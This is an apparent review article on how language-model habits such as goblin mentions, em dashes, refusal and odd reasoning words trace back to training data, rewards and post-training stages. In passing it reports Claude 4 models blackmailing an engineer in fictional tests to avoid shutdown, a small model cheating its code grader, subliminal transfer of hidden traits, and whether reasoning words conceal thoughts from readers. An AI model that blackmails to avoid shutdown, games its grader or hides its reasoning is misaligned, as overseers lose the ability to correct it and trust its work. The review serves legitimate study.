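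Comparing random prompts with random training pairs also revealed habits that nobody had specified in advance. One group of prompts showed that DPO had taught the model to bold section titles, and another showed that DPO had taught the model to give longer replies to short greetings. Xiao and Aranguri did not test these habits by retraining without the matching pairs, because each test requires a full DPO run and they chose to test harmful compliance thoroughly instead.

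### Predicting habits before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what a preference dataset will teach a model before anyone trains on it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal. They group features that tend to be active together and predict that training will strengthen the groups that are more active in accepted responses than in rejected ones.

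They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the preference data for Ai2's OLMo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs. Predictions that started from features of the responses had an R² of 0.9, accounting for 90% of the variation in the measured changes. Predictions that started from particular types of prompt had an R² of 0.58. Many of these types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had little to learn from.

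The R² of 0.9 shows that Dolci as a whole predicts the direction of change, but it doesn't prove that a habit came from a particular group of pairs, because it doesn't show what would happen without them. The test was also narrow, since the team used the same kind of features to make the predictions and measure the results, and took the test prompts from Dolci itself. To check the method on a habit with a known cause, they planted examples about goblins in the data and could largely prevent the resulting habit.

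The predictions can reveal habits that nobody would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a company article that also promotes software for this purpose, describes a group of preference pairs requesting fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The accepted responses contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. After DPO, the model complied enthusiastically with such requests.

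Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching DPO examples to stop the model from learning to write unwanted fan fiction, but the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that SFT had already taught the habit and that related DPO examples strengthened it. Examples from one training stage can therefore look like the source of a habit that the model partly learned in an earlier stage.

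Their experiment on formatting is the most relevant to punctuation. DPO on Dolci had increased the use of bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables. The team tried to prevent one of these habits at a time and counted all five by searching for the characters in the model's answers. Some runs removed examples or single tokens that a detector had flagged. Others changed the reward to

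new reward = old reward − *λ* × (detector's score for the habit)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Removing tokens and changing the reward worked best, and generally cost the model little accuracy on other tasks.

However, most methods reduced the other four habits as well as the one they targeted. The model may have learned the five habits as one general style, the detectors may have been unable to tell them apart, or the same answers may tend to contain several of them. The simple classifiers that the team trained to detect one habit seemed to respond to heavy formatting in general. The sparse autoencoder's features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less. So if em dashes become rarer after someone removes examples with bold text, that doesn't show that bold text causes em dashes.

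### When removing the examples changes little

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a less encouraging result for SFT. They took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after mid-training and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's SFT data. They then studied seven behaviours that appeared stronger after this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning politically liberal, telling users "your feelings are valid" and refusing harmful requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had a language model score the answers.

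They ranked the training examples in four ways:

- EK-FAC, the influence approximation from the earlier sections.
- A version of Goodfire's activation method. SFT examples have no rejected response, so this version measured how the activations for each example changed between the model before and after SFT.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations. They trained it on invented answers that strongly showed or avoided the behaviour.
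- A language model that read every example and scored it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of random examples. At 10%, refusal was the only behaviour for which the rankings clearly worked better than chance. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest also seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had gone badly, and the model scored low on every other behaviour too. Removing 25% gave broadly similar results.

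The model used the phrase "your feelings are valid", though only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 highly ranked examples did not make the model use the phrase less. The 50 may still have mattered, because the rankings may have missed some of them. Removing exactly those 50 would be a more direct test. For bold text, Rosser and Lee instead edited the data to delete the asterisks that mark it, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

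One possible explanation is that the ranking methods don't work, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

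| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

The language model and the probe clearly worked here. EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation method but reduced the behaviour much less, so the number of risky examples a method finds is not a reliable measure of its effect on the behaviour. The test was also much easier than the real task, because half of its data was harmful and about one subject, whereas the sentence about feelings appeared in a tiny share of a varied dataset.

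Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures. SFT may teach these behaviours through weak signals in nearly all the examples, or the model may have learned them before SFT as part of a general assistant character, which almost any assistant data can bring out.

They trained models only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and comments about feelings being valid were less common, and refusal did not increase. Refusal came back when they added to the coding data the examples that their methods had linked to it. These results are good evidence that those examples teach refusal, and that the other behaviours don't depend on examples that openly show them.

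OLMo 3's mid-training supports the second explanation because it already included instruction and reasoning data, some of it from Tülu 3. Rosser and Lee also found that the mid-trained model often failed to give a usable answer. When they made it begin with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the model after SFT, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Part of what looked like a new habit was therefore the ability to answer as an assistant. When they repeated two of the removal tests on a version without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for comments about feelings.

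The evidence has limits. Even after SFT, the test model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. One commenter on the post objected that its title claimed too much, and a member of the team agreed that the results do not apply to filtering pretraining data. Another commenter argued that the features that bring out an assistant character may be spread across the text in ways people can't recognise. Someone replied that an expert might still notice a slight slant in each document, at least in a similar earlier experiment the commenter had mentioned.

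A third commenter tried to reproduce the result for bold text with Claude's help. The post had reported that the share of answers with bold text rose from 29% before SFT to 96% after it. The commenter found 69% before SFT when using a chat format, which would mean that SFT caused a much smaller increase. They also found that deleting the bold marks did reduce bold text in the answers if the edits covered the right data and not only the coding examples. They warned that they had worked quickly, might have made errors, and may have used different questions. Until someone repeats the experiment with the original code and data, the claim that removing bold text from SFT data has no effect is doubtful.

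These results are compatible with the more successful cases. Xiao and Aranguri studied a change in refusal that the model hardly showed before DPO. Refusal was also the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. "I hope it is correct" is a fixed phrase that the base model did not produce without SFT examples containing it. Bold text and balanced arguments, however, are common in all kinds of writing and probably in every training stage. Removing fine-tuning examples is therefore more likely to work for a rare phrase or a clear change between stages than for a general habit of style.

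### Deleting an example or rewriting it

Removing a training example may change a model's behavior very little, but changing what the example teaches could have a different effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, partly in response to Rosser and Lee's findings. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the SFT examples by whether they should strengthen or weaken abstention, then selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and changed it in different ways.

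They deleted the selected examples, counted them twice, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with either abstentions or examples of the opposite behavior. All runs for a model used the same settings and example order, so neither could explain the differences between runs.

Deleting examples or counting them double had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting examples had much larger effects in the intended direction, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. The examples most clearly about unanswerable questions were not the best to rewrite for increasing abstention. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of these already had a suitable response, so there was little to change.

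They repeated the experiment with refusal in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the model's scores on one benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. Training on the unchanged data gave a score of 0.792.

| Change | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Counted double | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
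| Rewritten towards refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten against refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Removing the examples in the first column gave the same result as removing those in the second. If the influence scores had been right about deletion, the first removal would have made the model less safe and the second would have made it safer. Rewriting towards refusal worked best on the selected examples, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests, and its score on a test for this fell from 0.516 to as low as 0.252. Rewriting against refusal did almost as much damage with random examples as with the best selected ones on this benchmark, but the selected ones did more on another.

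This result is useful for changing a model but less useful for finding the source of a habit, because rewriting an example teaches the model something new. The experiment shows which prompts are good places to teach refusal, not which examples originally taught it. The response swaps in Xiao and Aranguri's study have the same problem. In both cases, deleting examples is the better test of where the behaviour came from, even though the effects are smaller.

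### Deciding which stage a behaviour came from

When individual examples are too hard to trace, an investigator may still be able to identify the training stage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic did this for a more serious behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team considered three explanations:

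- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training for other skills had generalised badly.
- Safety training had not covered these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely right. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test scenarios the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character in particular, and that the model otherwise predicted that AI systems in dramatic stories would behave badly.

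The team tested the role of pretraining by changing those expectations. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, then on a generic set of chats. It misbehaved much less than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's intended values lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

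Changes to the fine-tuning data also reduced misbehaviour. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of chats in which users, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice, even though these chats looked nothing like the misbehaviour.

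To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues followed several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Behaviour improved during this stage, even in the version trained without the special documents, and the benefits of the documents lasted. They take this as evidence that neither safety training nor training for other skills had caused the blackmail.

The argument is stronger against the first explanation than against the second. The reinforcement learning in this test used only harmlessness tasks, which the team had chosen as the most likely to reduce bad behaviour, so the test does not show what a long run of coding or other skill-based tasks would do. The experiments with stories have a different weakness. New stories about good AI systems might improve a model regardless of where it had learned to blackmail, so an improvement does not identify the original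 cause.

Gaps in safety training are still a well-supported explanation, since several kinds of evidence support it and better coverage helped. The more specific claim that the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction is plausible but untested. Testing it would require pretraining a model without those stories and giving it the same post-training.

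## Habits that come from rewards and from model-written text

Anthropic looked for a reward behind its models' blackmail and found little sign of one. OpenAI did find a reward behind its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how it traced the habit.

### Following the goblins back to a reward

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first saw clearly that the model kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

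OpenAI began by checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics, because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing linked the increase to the release, but a new model differs from the old one in too many ways for a word count to identify the cause.

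The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the team split ChatGPT's traffic by setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, "Nerdy", added instructions to act as an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the setting as without it:

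(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The argument is fair, but a model told to be playful might talk about goblins without any special training. Instructions to be playful could not easily explain why the habit grew from one release to the next, so the team examined the training that had taught the model to follow them.

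OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare how rewards had scored answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the compared answers came from the same task, the difference can't be due to some topics leading to both creature words and high scores.

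The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word, though. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the higher scores may have been for that playfulness. Scoring the same answer twice, once with "goblin" and once with a plainer word, would show whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or how much higher the scores were.

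The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without them. The team therefore tracked the words through training with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3% of answers, the rate without them might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%. A habit that spreads this way can still be far more common where it started. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

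### How the habit got into the training data

OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit from one stage of training to the next:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for SFT.
5. Training on the examples makes the model even more likely to use the word.

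Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and such an answer is 1.5 times as likely as any other to become an SFT example. If the next model reproduces the proportions in its examples, each round multiplies the odds of a goblin by 1.5:

odds after *k* rounds = (1/99) × 1.5ᵏ

The share of answers with a goblin reaches about 7% after five rounds and 37% after ten. If mentioning goblins didn't affect the reward, the factor would be 1 and the share would stay at 1%. In this simplified version, copying preserves the habit and the reward makes it more common. Copying could also spread the habit if developers used answers written under the Nerdy instructions as training examples without those instructions. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

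The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its SFT data contained many examples of both words. The team also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

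As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals". The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

OpenAI's findings are consistent with each other, and the comparison within tasks is stronger evidence than most outside studies of closed models can provide. But the findings don't include a retraining test, in which a second model goes through the same training without the Nerdy reward. Outsiders can't run one or recalculate the 76.2%, because OpenAI hasn't released the reward, the audited datasets or the answers. They also can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reward and how much from the SFT examples. It is also unclear whether people or a model produced the reward scores. Mother Jones attributes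 them to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal.

OpenAI could find the cause, a score attached to answers the model wrote after pretraining, because it had those answers and their scores. A search of the pretraining corpus would have returned fairy tales, fantasy novels and game guides, which explain how the model learned the word but not why it started using it in answers about ovens. Earlier models were presumably trained on much the same stories. An influence function limited to pretraining documents would also have missed the cause.

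GPT-5.5's SFT data contains examples that mention goblins, and a tool such as TURF might well have reported them as the likely source of the habit. They probably strengthened it, so removing them was sensible. But if OpenAI's account is right, many of them reproduced a habit that an earlier model already had. To tell whether an example started the habit or reproduced it, an investigator needs to know which model wrote the example, when, and under which instructions.

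### When a habit spreads beyond its original prompt

The goblins prompted an outside experiment on why some habits stay with the instructions under which a model learned them and others spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin". They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and tested every copy under the other prompts as well. They measured how narrowly the habit generalised by

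narrowness = (goblin rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% of answers with other prompts, a gap of only 9.6 points. With a "playful mentor" prompt, the closest match to OpenAI's case, the team reports a gap of 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

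Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a prompt changes the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three other behaviours, for 120 fine-tuned models in total. The more a prompt changed the activity, the narrower the habit, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They then trained the model to respond under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, which brought its internal activity in the two cases closer together. When they later trained the goblin habit under the playful prompt, it spread a little further, and its narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3. For cheating on coding tests, narrowness fell from 18.5 to about zero.

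The playful-mentor result can be consistent with OpenAI's account because the two use different measures. OpenAI reports relative growth, which can be equal in two settings even if nearly all uses of "goblin" occur in one of them. Zhao and colleagues also trained their model differently, by putting the word in every example instead of rewarding it. In their separate test with reinforcement learning, Qwen learned to cheat the program that graded its code. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A reward can therefore produce a habit that spreads well beyond the training prompt, at least in a small model.

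They also limited the spread by adding a penalty for changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. This reduced Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A similar penalty might have limited OpenAI's goblin problem to Nerdy users, but nobody has tried this on a model of that size with the original reward.

### "Delve" and human feedback

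Researchers have also suspected rewards of causing ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve", but without access to its training. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first identified the overused words. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024, and set aside those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had. One of the 21, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed.

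Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT used these words far more often than they appear in scientific abstracts, Wikipedia, news and other likely parts of its training text. They couldn't inspect the training text itself, but the comparison is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the words were common there.

They also tested a popular theory that the words come from varieties of English spoken by the workers who rate answers, such as Nigerian English. They found no sign of this in a collection of English from different countries. But most of its national samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020. At that rate, a sample could easily contain the word once or not at all, so the theory remains open.

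A comparison of Llama 2 before and after post-training pointed to the later stages of training. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions were to the base and chat models, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. The base model's scores were almost the same, at 1.616 for the human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. The chat model's were 1.051 and 0.886, so post-training had made ChatGPT's style more predictable to it. This may have nothing to do with the 21 words, since the two kinds of abstract differ in other ways.

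Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word use in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the instruction-tuned model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The largest percentage increases are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million in 2.3 million words amounts to about one occurrence. The overall pattern is much more reliable, since 813 of the 814 words that the instruction-tuned model used significantly more than the base model were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

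This is good evidence that post-training causes the overuse. It is weaker evidence that human feedback is the cause, because the instruction-tuned model had also gone through other stages, including SFT. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing suggests the other stages contribute. The Tülu 3 experiments give some reason to doubt that, since SFT examples alone taught that model to write "I hope it is correct".

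In 2024, Juzek and Ward tested human feedback more directly by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspect words. The results were inconclusive. Participants preferred the abstract without these words when the other had "delve" in its first sentence, perhaps because they already associated "delve" with AI. Otherwise, they had no significant preference.

In the 2025 experiment, Llama wrote up to 500 versions of each abstract from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward removed versions with the best-known AI words, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the words that Llama's post-training had promoted. They recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire raters, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the promoted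 words.

They consider this highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave about 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and abstracts, but it compares the average preference of 0.524 with zero instead of 0.5, the value expected by chance. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 and could well be a coincidence.

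If the preference is real, training could magnify it. Llama 3 learned from human preferences through DPO. In the theory behind DPO, fully fitting the preferences multiplies the model's odds of writing one answer instead of another by

(odds that raters prefer it)^(1/*β*)

where *β* controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% gives odds of 1.10. With *β* at 0.1, the model's odds would grow by a factor of 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6. That factor would apply to whole abstracts that differ in many words, so the effect on any one word would be smaller.

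Neither study ran the retraining test, which would mean training a model on preferences with and without the suspect words. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review current to October 2026, still describes the mechanism as unsettled. It also found few comparable measurements of the newest models. Outsiders who want to take such measurements can't assume that a model's name always refers to the same weights, because in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name.

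### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Filtering out creature words only works if the habit travels in those words. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text has no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same design:

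1. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers and separators, until they had 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on these examples without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

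The student often named the teacher's animal, even though the lists in its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. A search of that data for "cat" would have found nothing.

The trait leaves a statistical trace in the numbers, because the teacher's instructions slightly change which ones it picks. Schrodi and others, as described by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a related explanation from Blank and colleagues, in which the teacher's instructions act much like a fixed vector added to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector in order to reproduce the numbers, and that vector also affects its answers about animals.

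This would explain why the effect usually requires a teacher and student built from the same model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. When they fine-tuned and tested Qwen2.5-7B with its standard system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they changed only the test prompt, the share reached at most 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT and at most 13.1% with an empty prompt.

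Subliminal learning also depended on the method of fine-tuning. Like Cloud and colleagues in their tests of open models, the team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The rank, which determines the size of that set, had to be neither too low nor too high. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for wolves at rank 32 or 64, depending on the experiment. When the team trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. So subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for a habit in a model whose developer fine-tuned all its weights. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

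A student model may show a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite colour often became more likely to name related colours as well. An investigator who traces a habit by its exact wording could therefore miss a teacher whose habit was slightly different.

Rewards can carry a hidden preference too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model, built from the same base model as the students and made to favour one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The students never saw any text from the judge. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, they compared each run with one whose judge favoured a different animal.

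The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two before scoring. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference reliably moved towards the judge's animal. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the effect. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, which explains part of how the preference reached the student. However, the effects were tiny. A shift within the range they found changes the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of these combinations the student's actual choice of animal barely changed.

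The goblin reward was different because it favoured a word that anyone could see in the answers. But the experiment still shows that a model can pick up a judge's preferences even when the judge's text is kept out of the training data.

Searching the data for these traits is difficult because the user must already know what the trait is, a limitation that *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out in several existing safeguards. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* proposes looking at the student's weights instead. The method compares the change made by fine-tuning with directions that represent words in the base model, and needs no access to the training data. It can identify the trait but not the examples that carried it.

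### Odd words in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models with rewards for reaching a correct answer, and after long training the reasoning can become very strange. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes a trace that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The post compares six possible explanations and what each would predict:

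| Explanation | How the odd words would arise | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | The words help the model reason more efficiently | Removing them hurts performance a great deal, and their frequencies follow the same pattern as in human languages |
| By-products | The words happened to appear in successful answers | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
| A fresh start | Filler helps the model break out of repetitive reasoning | They come in large chunks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
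| Concealment | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | They are more common when a human is likely to check |
| Natural drift | Nothing keeps the model's language stable | Penalising them costs no performance |
| Conflicting procedures | Two learned ways of responding interfere with each other | They appear mostly with unusual questions |

The second explanation resembles the goblin case. Reinforcement learning normally scores a whole answer, so when an answer succeeds, training makes everything in it a little more likely, including words that didn't help it succeed. *Towards a Typology* calls these by-products "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology, and compares them to an athlete's lucky socks.

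A commenter on the post quoted a description of this process from a Meta report on a coding model. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at first, but it can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a small example from fiction. Models trained on their own scores inserted strange tokens into stories, and in one story a string of symbols interrupts an otherwise normal sentence about a reporter.

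According to 1a3orn's post, when working on ordinary science puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as the word appears in normal human text. On puzzles designed to test its alignment, where a reader might be looking for bad intentions, the figure was 6,943. If o3 used the word to hide its thoughts, it should have used it more on the alignment puzzles. This is reasonable evidence that o3 didn't use the word for that purpose, but it doesn't show what the word was for.

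Some evidence also suggests that drift is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language and reported slightly worse performance. If the language mixing were only drift, discouraging it should not have hurt performance. However, mixing human languages may be more useful to a model than repeating a word like "marinade".

Removing the odd words and measuring the effect on performance may not show which of the first three explanations is right. Jozdien, a commenter who was finishing a paper on the subject, expected performance to fall somewhat, though not by much. But Jozdien also pointed out that a model without its usual words is in an unfamiliar situation, which could hurt its performance even if the words did nothing. Different explanations could also apply at different stages of training. 1a3orn suggests that a word might begin as a by-product,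 survive because it interrupts repetitive reasoning, and later acquire a real use. A test on the finished model would then reveal the word's latest role but not how the habit began.

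## Em dashes and the markdown explanation

The em dash (—) is the habit that people most often associate with language models. Around 2024, readers noticed how often ChatGPT used it, and younger internet users began calling it the "ChatGPT hyphen", according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*. Each em dash is normal English and only the frequency is odd, so the proposed explanations concern kinds of text and stages of training instead of individual documents. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the habit to markdown, a data format.

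### Markdown in training text

Markdown is a notation for marking layout in plain text. John Gruber published it in 2004, in collaboration with Aaron Swartz, as a tool for turning plain text into web pages. At the start of a line, a number sign makes a heading and a hyphen makes a list item. Pairs of asterisks around a phrase make it bold, and three hyphens on their own line draw a horizontal line across the page.

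Programmers write most of the documentation on GitHub in markdown, and Stack Overflow and Reddit have used it for posts. The Pile draws heavily on GitHub and on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Model developers also add markdown when they convert web pages into training text, as Microsoft AI does with scientific pages, so a model can learn markdown from pages whose authors never used it.

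Freeburg found no precise public estimate of how much training text is in markdown. The amount probably varies a lot. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted markdown headings in samples of 100,000 documents from two open corpora and found them about 800 times as frequent in the Pile as in Dolma.

### From boundary markers to em dashes

The em dash has no function in markdown, so Freeburg does not claim that models copy it from there. The argument is less direct:

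1. Much of the well-organised text on the web is in markdown, so developers who select for quality also select for markdown.
2. Hyphens in this text mark boundaries between list items or sections. A model that trains on it learns a general habit of marking boundaries with dashes.
3. In ordinary prose, the em dash is the one kind of dash that can mark such a boundary within a sentence, so the habit shows up as em dashes.
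4. When a user asks for prose without markdown, the model leaves out headings, lists and bold text. It can keep the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation.
5. Post-training then makes the habit stronger or weaker, depending on the company.

Freeburg tested the fourth step by asking twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set freely and another under an instruction to write "in flowing prose paragraphs only", without markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. The essays totaled about 240,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three topics because of usage limits.

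The table gives em dashes and markdown features per 1,000 words. The markdown features are headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists.

| Model | Em dashes, free | Em dashes, no markdown allowed | Markdown features, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
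| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by human writers. The essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was about three times their average but still within their range.

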